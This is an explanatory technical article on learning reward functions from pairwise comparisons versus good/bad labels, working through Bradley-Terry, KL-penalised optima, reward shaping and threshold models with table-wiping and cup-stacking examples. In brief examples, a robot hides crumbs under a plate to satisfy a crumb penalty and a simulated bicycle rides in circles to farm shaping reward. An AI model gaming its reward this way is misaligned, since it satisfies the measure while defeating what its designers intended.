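# Learning rewards from comparisons and from good/bad labels: when the two lead to the same policy

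## Comparisons and good/bad labels as two sources of a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores what happened, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A designer normally writes the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Reward learning instead fits a model to people's judgements of example behaviour and uses the model's output as the reward. People can pick the better of two examples or label a single example good or bad. Either kind of judgement can produce a reward function, but it isn't obvious whether the two reward functions will lead a system to the same behaviour.

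*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses cleaning a table as one of the tasks to motivate the idea. A hand-written reward would have to work from the robot's sensors. A simple one, such as a penalty for every crumb the camera can see, would reward the robot as much for hiding crumbs under a plate as for removing them. A person watching the robot can easily tell the difference.

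A trajectory is one full attempt at the table, made up of the states the robot passed through and the actions it took. The rewards along the trajectory add up to its return, written R. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard definitions, except that its return can also give later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

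The same terms apply to language models. Suppose someone asks a model for a short note declining a wedding invitation. The prompt is the starting state, the whole response is a single action, and the trajectory ends there. Its return is how well the note answers the prompt.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the robot acts under its current policy and produces trajectories. A person watches two clips from these trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A neural network learns a reward from all the comparisons collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on that reward. These processes run at the same time, so the person keeps comparing clips of what the robot has most recently learned to do.

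Getting from "this one is better" to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b))

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If one table-wipe has a return 1.39 higher than another, the annotator picks it with probability 0.80 and picks the worse wipe with probability 0.20. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

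*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each of the two responses and reports whichever total is larger. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Ralph Bradley, one of the two people the Bradley-Terry model is named after, wrote in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that the two models give very similar results in applications. So the exact shape of the curve is partly a matter of convenience, and the assumption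 that each response or trajectory has one true value matters more.

Nobody knows R, so the network starts with a guess, R̂, and improves it with a loss called cross-entropy. For each comparison, R̂ implies a probability for the choice the person actually made, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If R̂ gave the person's choice a probability of 0.80, the loss is 0.22. If the person went the other way, R̂ had given that choice only 0.20, and the loss is 1.61. Over the whole dataset:

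loss = −Σ log σ(R̂(winner) − R̂(loser))

Training adjusts R̂ to minimize this sum, which is the same as maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each clip and discard incomparable pairs. They also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, whereas the plain formula's error rate falls to zero as the gap in reward widens.

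With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses the same formula and loss, with a separate reward model for each user.

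### From good/bad labels to a reward

Good/bad labels are simpler to collect than comparisons. The annotator watches one attempt at the table, or reads one note declining the invitation, and labels it good or bad. The dataset is a list of trajectories, each with its label.

A classifier then learns to predict the verdict. For a trajectory τ it computes a score f(τ), which can be any number, and passes it through the sigmoid to get p = σ(f(τ)), the predicted probability that an annotator says "good". The loss is cross-entropy again:

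loss = −Σ over good log σ(f(τ)) − Σ over bad log(1 − σ(f(τ)))

Two natural choices for the reward are the probability p and its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The logit undoes the sigmoid, so it equals f(τ), the score the classifier computed just before p. For example, when p = 0.80, the logit is 1.39.

The two candidate rewards, logit and probability, put trajectories in the same order but space them very differently. Two excellent wipes with logits of 4 and 6 have probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, so the second is better by 2 in logit but by only 0.016 in probability. Whether this difference affects a policy depends on the risks and trade-offs the policy faces.

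Researchers have used good/bad labels in several ways. Kaufmann and colleagues classify such labels as "critique" and describe work by Fu and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues that used binary labels of task success. Singh and colleagues also queried a person during training, who could correct cases where the classifier had wrongly accepted behaviour as a success. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), a cost threshold sorts recorded trajectories into desirable and undesirable sets. The method applies a sigmoid to a score that should be higher for desirable trajectories, but uses this to train a policy directly, without a separate reward model.

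The weak point of single judgements is that the annotator has to supply the standard for "good". Kaufmann and colleagues note that feedback on one example at a time lacks grounding and puts the burden of consistency on the person. In a comparison, the other clip serves as the standard. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

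### Classifying pairs and classifying single trajectories

Learning from comparisons trains a classifier, as learning from good/bad labels does, but the comparison classifier classifies pairs.

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier of the kind above, multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the intercept), and applies the sigmoid. Suppose a table-wiping score, with invented weights, is 3 times the share of crumbs removed, minus 2 for each cup knocked over. Wipe A removes 90% of the crumbs and knocks over one cup, so it scores 0.7. Wipe B removes 40% and knocks over none, so it scores 1.2. Bradley-Terry gives A a σ(0.7 − 1.2) = 38% chance of winning the comparison. Subtracting the features first gives the same result. A removes 0.5 more of the crumbs and knocks over one more cup, so the difference in scores is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −0.5. When the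 score is a weighted sum of features, fitting Bradley-Terry is therefore logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. Sun and colleagues trace this version to Springall in 1973. Current reward models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible neural network and keep the rest the same.

The features matter because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, and it can only do that by learning what good responses have in common. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public leaderboards for chatbots. One leaderboard study had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, which is enough data to give each model its own score. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison.

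Pair classification has no intercept. Swapping A and B must turn a 38% chance into a 62% chance, and adding a constant to the score difference would break that symmetry by giving a bonus to whichever clip came first. Subtracting the scores also removes anything the two trajectories share. Adding 10 to the return of every possible table-wipe leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the overall level of the reward can't be learned from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the learned rewards to an average of zero.

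A classifier of single trajectories does have an intercept. With the same weights and an intercept of −1, wipe A gets a logit of −0.3 and a 43% chance of a thumbs-up, while wipe B gets 0.2 and 55%. A logit of zero is now the point where the annotator is as likely to say good as bad. In this made-up case the two routes agree, because their scores differ only by the constant 1. With real data, the two routes may produce different weights. If someone gives a thumbs-down to every wipe with a toppled cup, however clean the table, the classifier learns a very heavy penalty for toppled cups. The same person's comparisons might imply a milder one.

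The word "pairwise" can mislead here, because a Bradley-Terry reward model needs pairs only during training. Once trained, it scores one trajectory at a time, as the good/bad classifier does, so the two rewards can be compared. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a pairwise reward model is instead one that reads two responses together and outputs the better one.

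Experiments have not settled whether comparisons or labels are better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) collects some of the evidence, which is mixed. Several methods build pairs even when they have a numerical score for each example. Guan and colleagues (2025) did this for steps in mathematical reasoning and reported higher accuracy than from predicting the scores directly, and Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in ranking the quality of speech recordings. In older experiments by Christiano and colleagues, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently ahead on Atari games. All of these experiments compare pairs with numerical scores, which carry more information than good/bad labels. They also measure how well training works with limited data,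 and two methods can differ on that even when they have the same optimal policy.

### Where the two routes came from

The comparison model is much older than reinforcement learning. Bradley credits the first version to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess competition in 1929. Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it in 1952 through taste tests, where it makes sense to serve two samples at a time because palates tire. The model gives each item a positive "worth", and the chance that i beats j is worth(i)/(worth(i) + worth(j)). Writing each worth as e^R gives the sigmoid formula.

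Bradley works through a later taste test of four variations of one product. The second beat the first in 112 of 140 tastings, while their fitted worths, 0.519 for the second and 0.108 for the first, imply about 116 wins. The counts differ because the same four worths must fit all the other pairings too. The third and fourth variations were never compared, but the model gives the third a 62% chance of beating the fourth, because both had been compared with the first two. This works only if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. A language model's annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so no such chain links responses to different prompts.

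According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently brought comparisons into reinforcement learning in 2011. The 2017 paper made the approach work with large neural networks and far more complex behaviour.

Training artificial agents with good/bad feedback has a separate history that starts closer to dog training. Some early systems used clicker training, in which the trainer gives only positive signals, to teach tricks to robotic and simulated dogs. Cobot, a software agent in the online text world LambdaMOO, used its users' feedback directly as its reward. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) instead had the agent learn a model of the trainer's feedback and choose the actions with the highest predicted feedback. The agent learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game. The trainer could press buttons or say "good" and "bad", as long as the signal was converted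 into a number.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and start to label behavior "bad" that they had earlier labeled "good". They had not tested this. If it is true, the labels from one training run don't all reflect the same standard.

### When do both routes reach the same policy?

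The same paper by Knox and Stone gives an exact answer for a simple case. If the learned model ranks the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer would, always taking the top-ranked action gives the same policy with the model's scores as with the trainer's, whatever the gaps between scores. But their agent considers only the trainer's expected reaction to its next action. An agent that maximises expected return also has to weigh a likely small success against an unlikely big one, and a poor step now against a better state later, so the gaps can affect its policy.

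Researchers who learn a reward from comparisons mostly take for granted that it has the same optimal policy as the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues remark that this is "(tacitly) assumed". They add that training a reward to predict comparisons and then using it to train an agent may produce a worse policy than intended, because those are different tasks. Learning from labels needs a similar assumption, plus some account of what makes a person say "good". For the robot at the table, the question is therefore what must be true of the annotators, and of the trajectories they see, for a reward learned from good/bad labels to have the same optimal policy as one learned from comparisons.

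## Which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged

A learned reward can differ from the true return without changing the optimal policy. For example, if it scored every table-wipe 10 points too high, the robot would still learn the same way of wiping. So we can test any learned reward by writing it as a changed version of R and checking whether the change alters the optimal policy.

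Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give this test a general form. Some reward functions would produce the same human judgements, so no amount of data can distinguish them. That ambiguity is harmless if those reward functions all have the same optimal policy. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the idea to choosing which comparisons to ask for. Their method skips questions that would make the reward estimate more precise without affecting the behaviour the designer cares about.

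Whether a change is harmless depends on how the system uses the reward:

| Change to the return | Best of N responses | Highest expected return, random outcomes | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to every return | Same | Same | Same |
| Add a prompt offset | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by a positive number k | Same | Same | Changes, as if β were β/k |
| Apply any order-preserving transformation, such as σ | Same | Can change | Can change |

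A prompt offset is an amount added equally to the scores of all responses to one prompt. It can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Choosing the best of N responses

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N notes declining the wedding invitation, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on how the scores rank the notes, so none of the four changes affects it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about best-of-N, and its results hold for any strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

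The proof assumes there are no ties, as does *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). In practice, rounding creates ties. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stored its rewards in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and on average only 6–40% of the values for a prompt were distinct, depending on the configuration. Applying σ before rounding would create more ties among excellent responses. Just below 1, bfloat16 can only represent numbers about 0.004 apart, so the probabilities for logits of 7 and 9 (0.9991 and 0.9999) both round to 1, while the logits themselves stay distinct.

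### When outcomes are random

Chance affects which trajectory a robot follows, so the aim is the highest expected return. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, and doubling every return doubles every expected return, so neither changes which policy is best. Adding an offset that depends only on the starting state doesn't change it either, because the policy doesn't affect the starting state.

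Order-preserving transformations are riskier. Suppose the robot can wipe around the cups, for a certain return of 1, or stack the cups out of the way and wipe the whole table. The stack holds with probability 0.4, for a return of 3. Otherwise it topples, for a return of 0. The expected returns favour stacking:

safe: 1

risky: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2

Now use σ(R) as the reward:

safe: σ(1) = 0.731

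risky: 0.4 × σ(3) + 0.6 × σ(0) = 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.681

The optimal policy is now to wipe around the cups, even though σ ranks the three outcomes correctly. On the true scale, the gap from 1 to 3 is twice the gap from 0 to 1, so stacking is worthwhile if it succeeds more than a third of the time. The sigmoid makes these gaps nearly equal (0.221 and 0.231), so stacking would have to succeed more than 51% of the time.

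So if a classifier's logit equals R, using the logit as the reward gives the right policy here, but using the probability gives the wrong one. Both would give the right policy if each action had only one possible outcome.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar gamble to prove that a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to determine the optimal policy when actions are risky. A safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays either a prize or −10, with equal probability. The risky action is optimal if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, though the three outcomes rank the same in both cases. They relate this to the distinction in utility theory between ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility, which also measures the gaps between them.

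### The KL-penalised optimum

Developers of language models often add a cost for moving too far from the model they started with. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The cost is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy π produces. For one prompt, the aim is to maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

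where r(y) is the reward for response y. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't increase the total, so the marginal benefit of probability must be the same for every response. This means that for some number K,

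r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = K for every y

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−K/β)

The last factor is the same for all responses, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof that no other policy does as well as π*. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Without the KL penalty, there may be many optimal policies. For example, if good responses earn 1 and bad ones earn 0, any policy that gives only good responses is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adding the penalty makes the optimal policy unique.

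*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

To see what the four changes do, suppose the reference policy writes a curt note 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time. The curt note's return is 0, the warm note's is 2, and β is 1. The optimal policy then writes the warm note 45% of the time. Adding 10 to both returns multiplies both terms by e^10, but Z grows by the same factor, so the probability stays at 45%. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt also leaves the policy unchanged, because each prompt has its own Z.

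Doubling the returns raises the warm note's share to 86%. Halving β would have the same effect, because the formula contains the reward only as r/β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same algebra for training in rounds, where each round's result becomes the next reference policy. Each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds have the same optimum as a single run with β/k. In the experiments, both approaches reached similar learned rewards, but training in rounds achieved a significantly higher true reward, which shows that two procedures with the same optimum can still produce different policies before they reach it.

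Replacing the returns by σ(R) cuts the warm note's share to 14%. With only two responses, a smaller β would restore the original share, but with three it generally wouldn't. If the returns are 0, 1 and 3, the sigmoid turns the gaps of 1 and 2 between successive returns into gaps of about 0.23 and 0.22, and dividing both by the same β can't restore their ratio. A developer who can retune β can therefore correct for a rescaled reward, but generally not for one transformed nonlinearly. The scale also has to be the same for all prompts, since they share one β.

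Some developers deliberately apply a nonlinear transformation to the reward, which changes the optimal policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that would beat a reference response with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With the raw Bradley-Terry reward and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by about 10. They argue that if the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between the two, and a learned reward probably can't measure that difference reliably. They instead use log σ(r − r_ref), the log of the probability of beating the reference response, where r_ref is the reference response's reward. With this reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

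In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at the same KL divergence, with other language models as judges. This is a reason to doubt that maximising the raw reward is always best, but the two rewards still have different optimal policies.

Subtracting r_ref removes the prompt offset, which comparisons leave unknown but which affects the result of a non-linear transformation. For example, if the rewards of two responses differ by 2, the predicted comparison between them is the same whatever the offset. But using log σ(r) as the reward with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.1 if the worse one's reward is −5, by 1.8 if it is 0, and by 1.006 if it is 5.

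### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant to every episode's return leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but adding a constant to every step's reward may change it. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal adds 1 and ends the episode, and the episode stops after 50 steps if the robot hasn't reached the goal. Going straight to the goal returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and wandering for all 50 steps returns −5.

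Now add 0.2 to the reward for every step, so that each step gives a reward of 0.1 instead of −0.1. Going straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while wandering returns 5. Wandering first and reaching the goal on step 50 returns 6, so the optimal policy no longer finishes promptly. The policy changes because the extra reward adds 1 to the return of the five-step trajectory but 10 to the return of a 50-step one. If every episode had the same length, it would add the same constant to every return, and the optimal policy would stay the same.

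Comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal the extra 0.2. It adds 2 to the total reward of each ten-step clip, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the totals. The reward that makes the robot finish and the one that makes it wander therefore fit the data equally well, however many clips people compare. Knox and colleagues found that the usual method did "catastrophically poorly" in grid worlds where episodes could end early, unless they added a fix. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to be the same length. They also propose a model in which people judge clips by how far the actions fall short of optimal ones, and its predictions do depend on the constant.

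Clips that show what happens after the goal can help identify the constant. Suppose everyone agrees that steps after the end of an episode earn zero. Adding the constant then raises the total reward of a ten-step clip by only 1 if the robot finishes after five steps, but by 2 if it wanders for all ten. This changes the predicted comparison between the two clips, so people's choices provide information about the constant.

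### Potential-based shaping

Some changes to the rewards for individual steps always leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner riding a simulated bicycle earned a reward for driving towards its goal but no penalty for driving away, and learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

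Klassen gives a small numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the learner can go back and forth forever, earning 1 per round trip.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

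new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight if it is below 1. If the potential rises by 3 with every step forward and γ = 1, a step back subtracts 3, so the round trip still lowers the total reward by 2.

Over a whole trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, a trajectory of T steps from s₀ to s_T has the new return

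R + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term would matter if terminal states had different potentials, so *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in all of them. In a task that never ends, the term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, the only added term left is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because the policy doesn't control the starting state s₀. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, including those that aren't optimal.

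*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common description of this result. An agent that moves in a circle can earn positive shaping rewards on some of the steps, but the result guarantees that no policy can raise its total by looping.

The same formula shows when adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −2 in every state, shaping adds 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 to each step, which is safe in a task that never ends. If reaching a goal ends the episode, the potential there must be zero, so adding 0.2 to every step no longer matches the formula. An offset that depends only on the prompt is a valid shaping term because a response ends the trajectory. The only potential left is the prompt's, so shaping adds −Φ(prompt) to the score of every response to that prompt.

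Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from positive scaling, potential-based shaping is the only kind of change guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged without further assumptions about the environment. In a particular environment, many other changes may also leave it unchanged. In the five-step example, the robot still heads straight for the goal if the reward for reaching it is raised from 1 to 5.

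### What infinitely many comparisons reveal

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare every pair of trajectories arbitrarily many times. The share who prefer a to b converges to σ(R(a) − R(b)). Each share corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so a share of 80% means a difference of about 1.39. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that these differences determine every return up to a single constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. They add that this depends on the annotators seeing everything that happened. Annotators for language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

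Skalse and colleagues, who proved the underlying result, also show that comparisons of whole trajectories determine the rewards of individual steps up to potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every starting state. These comparisons give no information about steps that the robot can never reach, so the learned reward may be useless in a new room where it can reach them. Comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward for every possible step, because people can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which would show the extra 0.2.

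We can infer the relative sizes of differences in return from these comparisons only because the annotators sometimes make mistakes. In the cup-stacking example, Bradley-Terry annotators prefer the return of 3 to the return of 1 in 88% of comparisons, and the return of 1 to the return of 0 in 73%, which implies that the first gap is twice as large as the second. Annotators who never made a mistake would choose the better outcome 100% of the time in both cases, and nobody could tell from their choices whether stacking was worth the risk. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons are an exception. One remedy is to have people compare gambles, such as a 40% chance of a spotless table against the certainty of a passable one. Even without mistakes, these choices determine the return up to an added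 constant and a positive scale factor.

Inferring reward gaps from annotators' mistakes depends on the assumed model of how people make them. If annotators are twice as decisive as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and choose a over b with probability σ(2(R(a) − R(b))), the network learns 2R. This has the same optimal policy as R when the aim is to maximize expected return, but with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β. If their mistakes follow a differently shaped curve, the learned gaps may be out of proportion, and the robot may then take too much or too little risk.

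## Good/bad labels generated by a threshold on the return

Suppose an annotator judges each table-wipe against a private standard, c. A wipe with a return far above c nearly always gets a "good", one far below c nearly always gets a "bad", and one with a return of exactly c gets each half the time. The simplest model that fits this description uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry:

P(good) = σ(R − c)

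If people label this way, good/bad labels and comparisons give the same reward apart from a constant. With enough labels, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probability for each trajectory equals the share of its labels that are "good". An ideal classifier therefore outputs σ(R − c), so its logit is R − c. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the same people's comparisons gives R plus an unknown constant. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the optimal policy, with or without a KL penalty, so both rewards lead to the same policy.

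For the robot that can wipe around the cups or try to stack them, let c = 1:

| Outcome | Return | P(good) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| The robot wipes around the cups | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The stack holds | 3 | 0.881 | 2 |

The logits have gaps of 1 and 2, as do the returns and the reward learned from comparisons. With the logit as the reward, stacking has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, against 0 for the safe wipe, so stacking is better by the same margin as with the true returns.

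The two methods agree because a label in this model is equivalent to a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose return is c. This requires four assumptions: labels follow the logistic curve, annotators are as noisy when they label as when they compare, the data cover every trajectory the policy might produce, and the classifier is flexible enough to represent R − c.

### Noise, mistakes and missing data

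If labels are more or less noisy than comparisons, the probability of "good" becomes σ(k(R − c)) for some positive k, so its logit is k(R − c). With k = 2, the three logits are −2, 0 and 4. Like any rescaling of the reward, the factor k changes the optimal policy only if there is a KL penalty.

One reason to expect such a difference is that an annotator comparing two trajectories can misjudge either one, while an annotator labelling a trajectory can misjudge only that one but may also apply a standard that drifts from one judgement to the next. If the standard drifts as much as the judgement of a trajectory does, labels and comparisons are equally noisy. If the standard never drifts and the errors follow a normal distribution, comparisons are about 1.4 times as noisy as labels, so the gaps learned from labels are about 1.4 times as large.

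An annotator who never makes mistakes and never changes the standard is a bigger problem. This annotator labels every wipe with a return above c "good", so the labels can't be used to tell a passable wipe from a spotless one. Error-free comparisons still show which wipe is better, though not by how much.

Careless mistakes change the shape of the curve. Suppose annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for comparisons. A perfect wipe is then labelled "good" only 95% of the time, so no logit can exceed 2.94. Two wipes whose returns are 4 and 6 above the threshold get logits of 2.65 and 2.90, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.25. With the same error rate, comparing the two wipes directly would give a logit of 1.68, because a difference of 2 lies on a steeper part of the curve. Accounting for random answers in the classifier's loss would correct the distortion,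 if the designer knows how common they are.

The result applies only to trajectories that people have labelled. If nobody labels a wipe that hides crumbs under a plate, the classifier has to extrapolate from similar wipes. One advantage of labels is that they put trajectories on one scale without a chain of comparisons linking them, provided the trajectories share a threshold.

The classifier also needs the right inputs. If its only input is the number of crumbs removed, it can't represent a penalty for toppled cups, and training finds the best fit to the data without one. That fit may differ between labels and comparisons, even when the same people supply both.

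### When the threshold varies

People probably don't hold every prompt to the same standard. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, assume that a factual question that demands precision has a higher threshold than a creative prompt, where small errors matter less. If the threshold for prompt x is c(x), the logit is R − c(x), so every response to that prompt gets the same offset. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the classifier needs data to learn the offset. Pairing a good response with a bad one to the same prompt would cancel the offset.

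The threshold is a bigger problem if it depends on the trajectory. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. Suppose an early wipe has a return of 1 when the threshold is 0, and a later wipe has a return of 3 when the threshold is 3. Their logits are 1 and 0, so the classifier ranks the worse wipe higher. A comparison avoids this because the annotator judges both wipes at the same time.

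Annotators may also disagree with each other about what counts as good enough. Suppose half of them have a threshold of 0 and half have a threshold of 6. The share who say "good" is the average of two sigmoids, which still rises with the return, so the order is right. The gaps are not:

| Return | Lenient annotators | Strict annotators | Average | Logit of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.251 | −1.09 |
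| 1 | 0.731 | 0.007 | 0.369 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0 |

The gap from 1 to 3 should be twice the gap from 0 to 1, but here they are almost equal, because at a return of 3 the lenient annotators already label nearly everything "good" and the strict ones still rarely do. With this reward, stacking the cups is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 51% of the time, instead of 33%. The robot has a 40% chance of success, so it wipes around the cups. If the same annotators agree on the returns, their comparisons give the right gaps, because comparisons don't use thresholds.

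If the dataset records who gave each label, the classifier can fit a separate threshold for each annotator. Its logit is then R minus that annotator's threshold, and the gaps are correct again.

Disagreement among annotators can also help. Suppose annotators make no mistakes, but their thresholds follow a logistic distribution with mean c and the same spread as the usual noise. Each annotator labels a trajectory "good" if its return R is above their threshold, so the share of "good" labels is exactly σ(R − c). The labels therefore give the correct gaps between returns, whereas the same annotators' comparisons would be unanimous and give only the ranking.

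### One label per episode

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies how an agent can learn from a single good/bad label at the end of each episode. One example is a robot folding clothes, where it is hard to score each movement but easy to check whether the clothes ended up folded.

In their model, a known formula turns each trajectory τ into a list of features φ(τ), and the label is "good" with probability σ(w·φ(τ)), where the weights w are unknown. This is the threshold model if w·φ(τ) equals R − c. The weight on a feature that is always 1 can supply the −c.

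Before each episode, their algorithm does three things:

1. It fits w to all the labels so far with logistic regression, plus a penalty on large weights.
2. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state by counting what happened in earlier episodes.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted chance of a "good", after adding a bonus for trajectories whose label or outcome is still uncertain.

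The bonus makes the agent try things it has little data on. If they turn out badly, the new data lower the prediction and the agent tries something else.

Chatterji and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in expected "good" labels compared with always using the optimal policy. After N episodes, the regret is at most proportional to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode falls like 1/√N, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many episodes. The bound also includes a factor of √κ, where κ measures how flat the sigmoid can get. κ grows roughly like e^B, where B is an upper bound on the size of the scores.

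Finding the policy in the third step may take too much computation. A second algorithm runs in polynomial time if the features add up over the steps of an episode and the agent can explore all of them, but its regret grows like N^(2/3).

### Maximising the label or the return

Chatterji and colleagues use the probability of a good label as the reward, so they maximise the expected label, E[σ(w·φ(τ))], rather than the expected logit, E[w·φ(τ)]. In a task with several steps, this choice also affects what information from earlier steps the policy needs.

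Suppose c = 4, and the robot reaches the cups after earning either 4 or 0 on the rest of the table. It can still add 1 for certain by wiping around them, or stack them for a 40% chance of adding 3. These are its chances of a "good":

| Return so far | Wipe around the cups | Stack the cups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.1% | 68.1% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 11.8% |

A robot that maximises the expected label plays safe when it is ahead and takes risks when it is behind. The cups are the same in both cases, so a policy that sees only the current state can't choose correctly in both. Chatterji and colleagues note that their optimal policy may be non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the history as well as the current state. A robot that maximises expected return doesn't need the history here, because stacking adds more on average in both cases.

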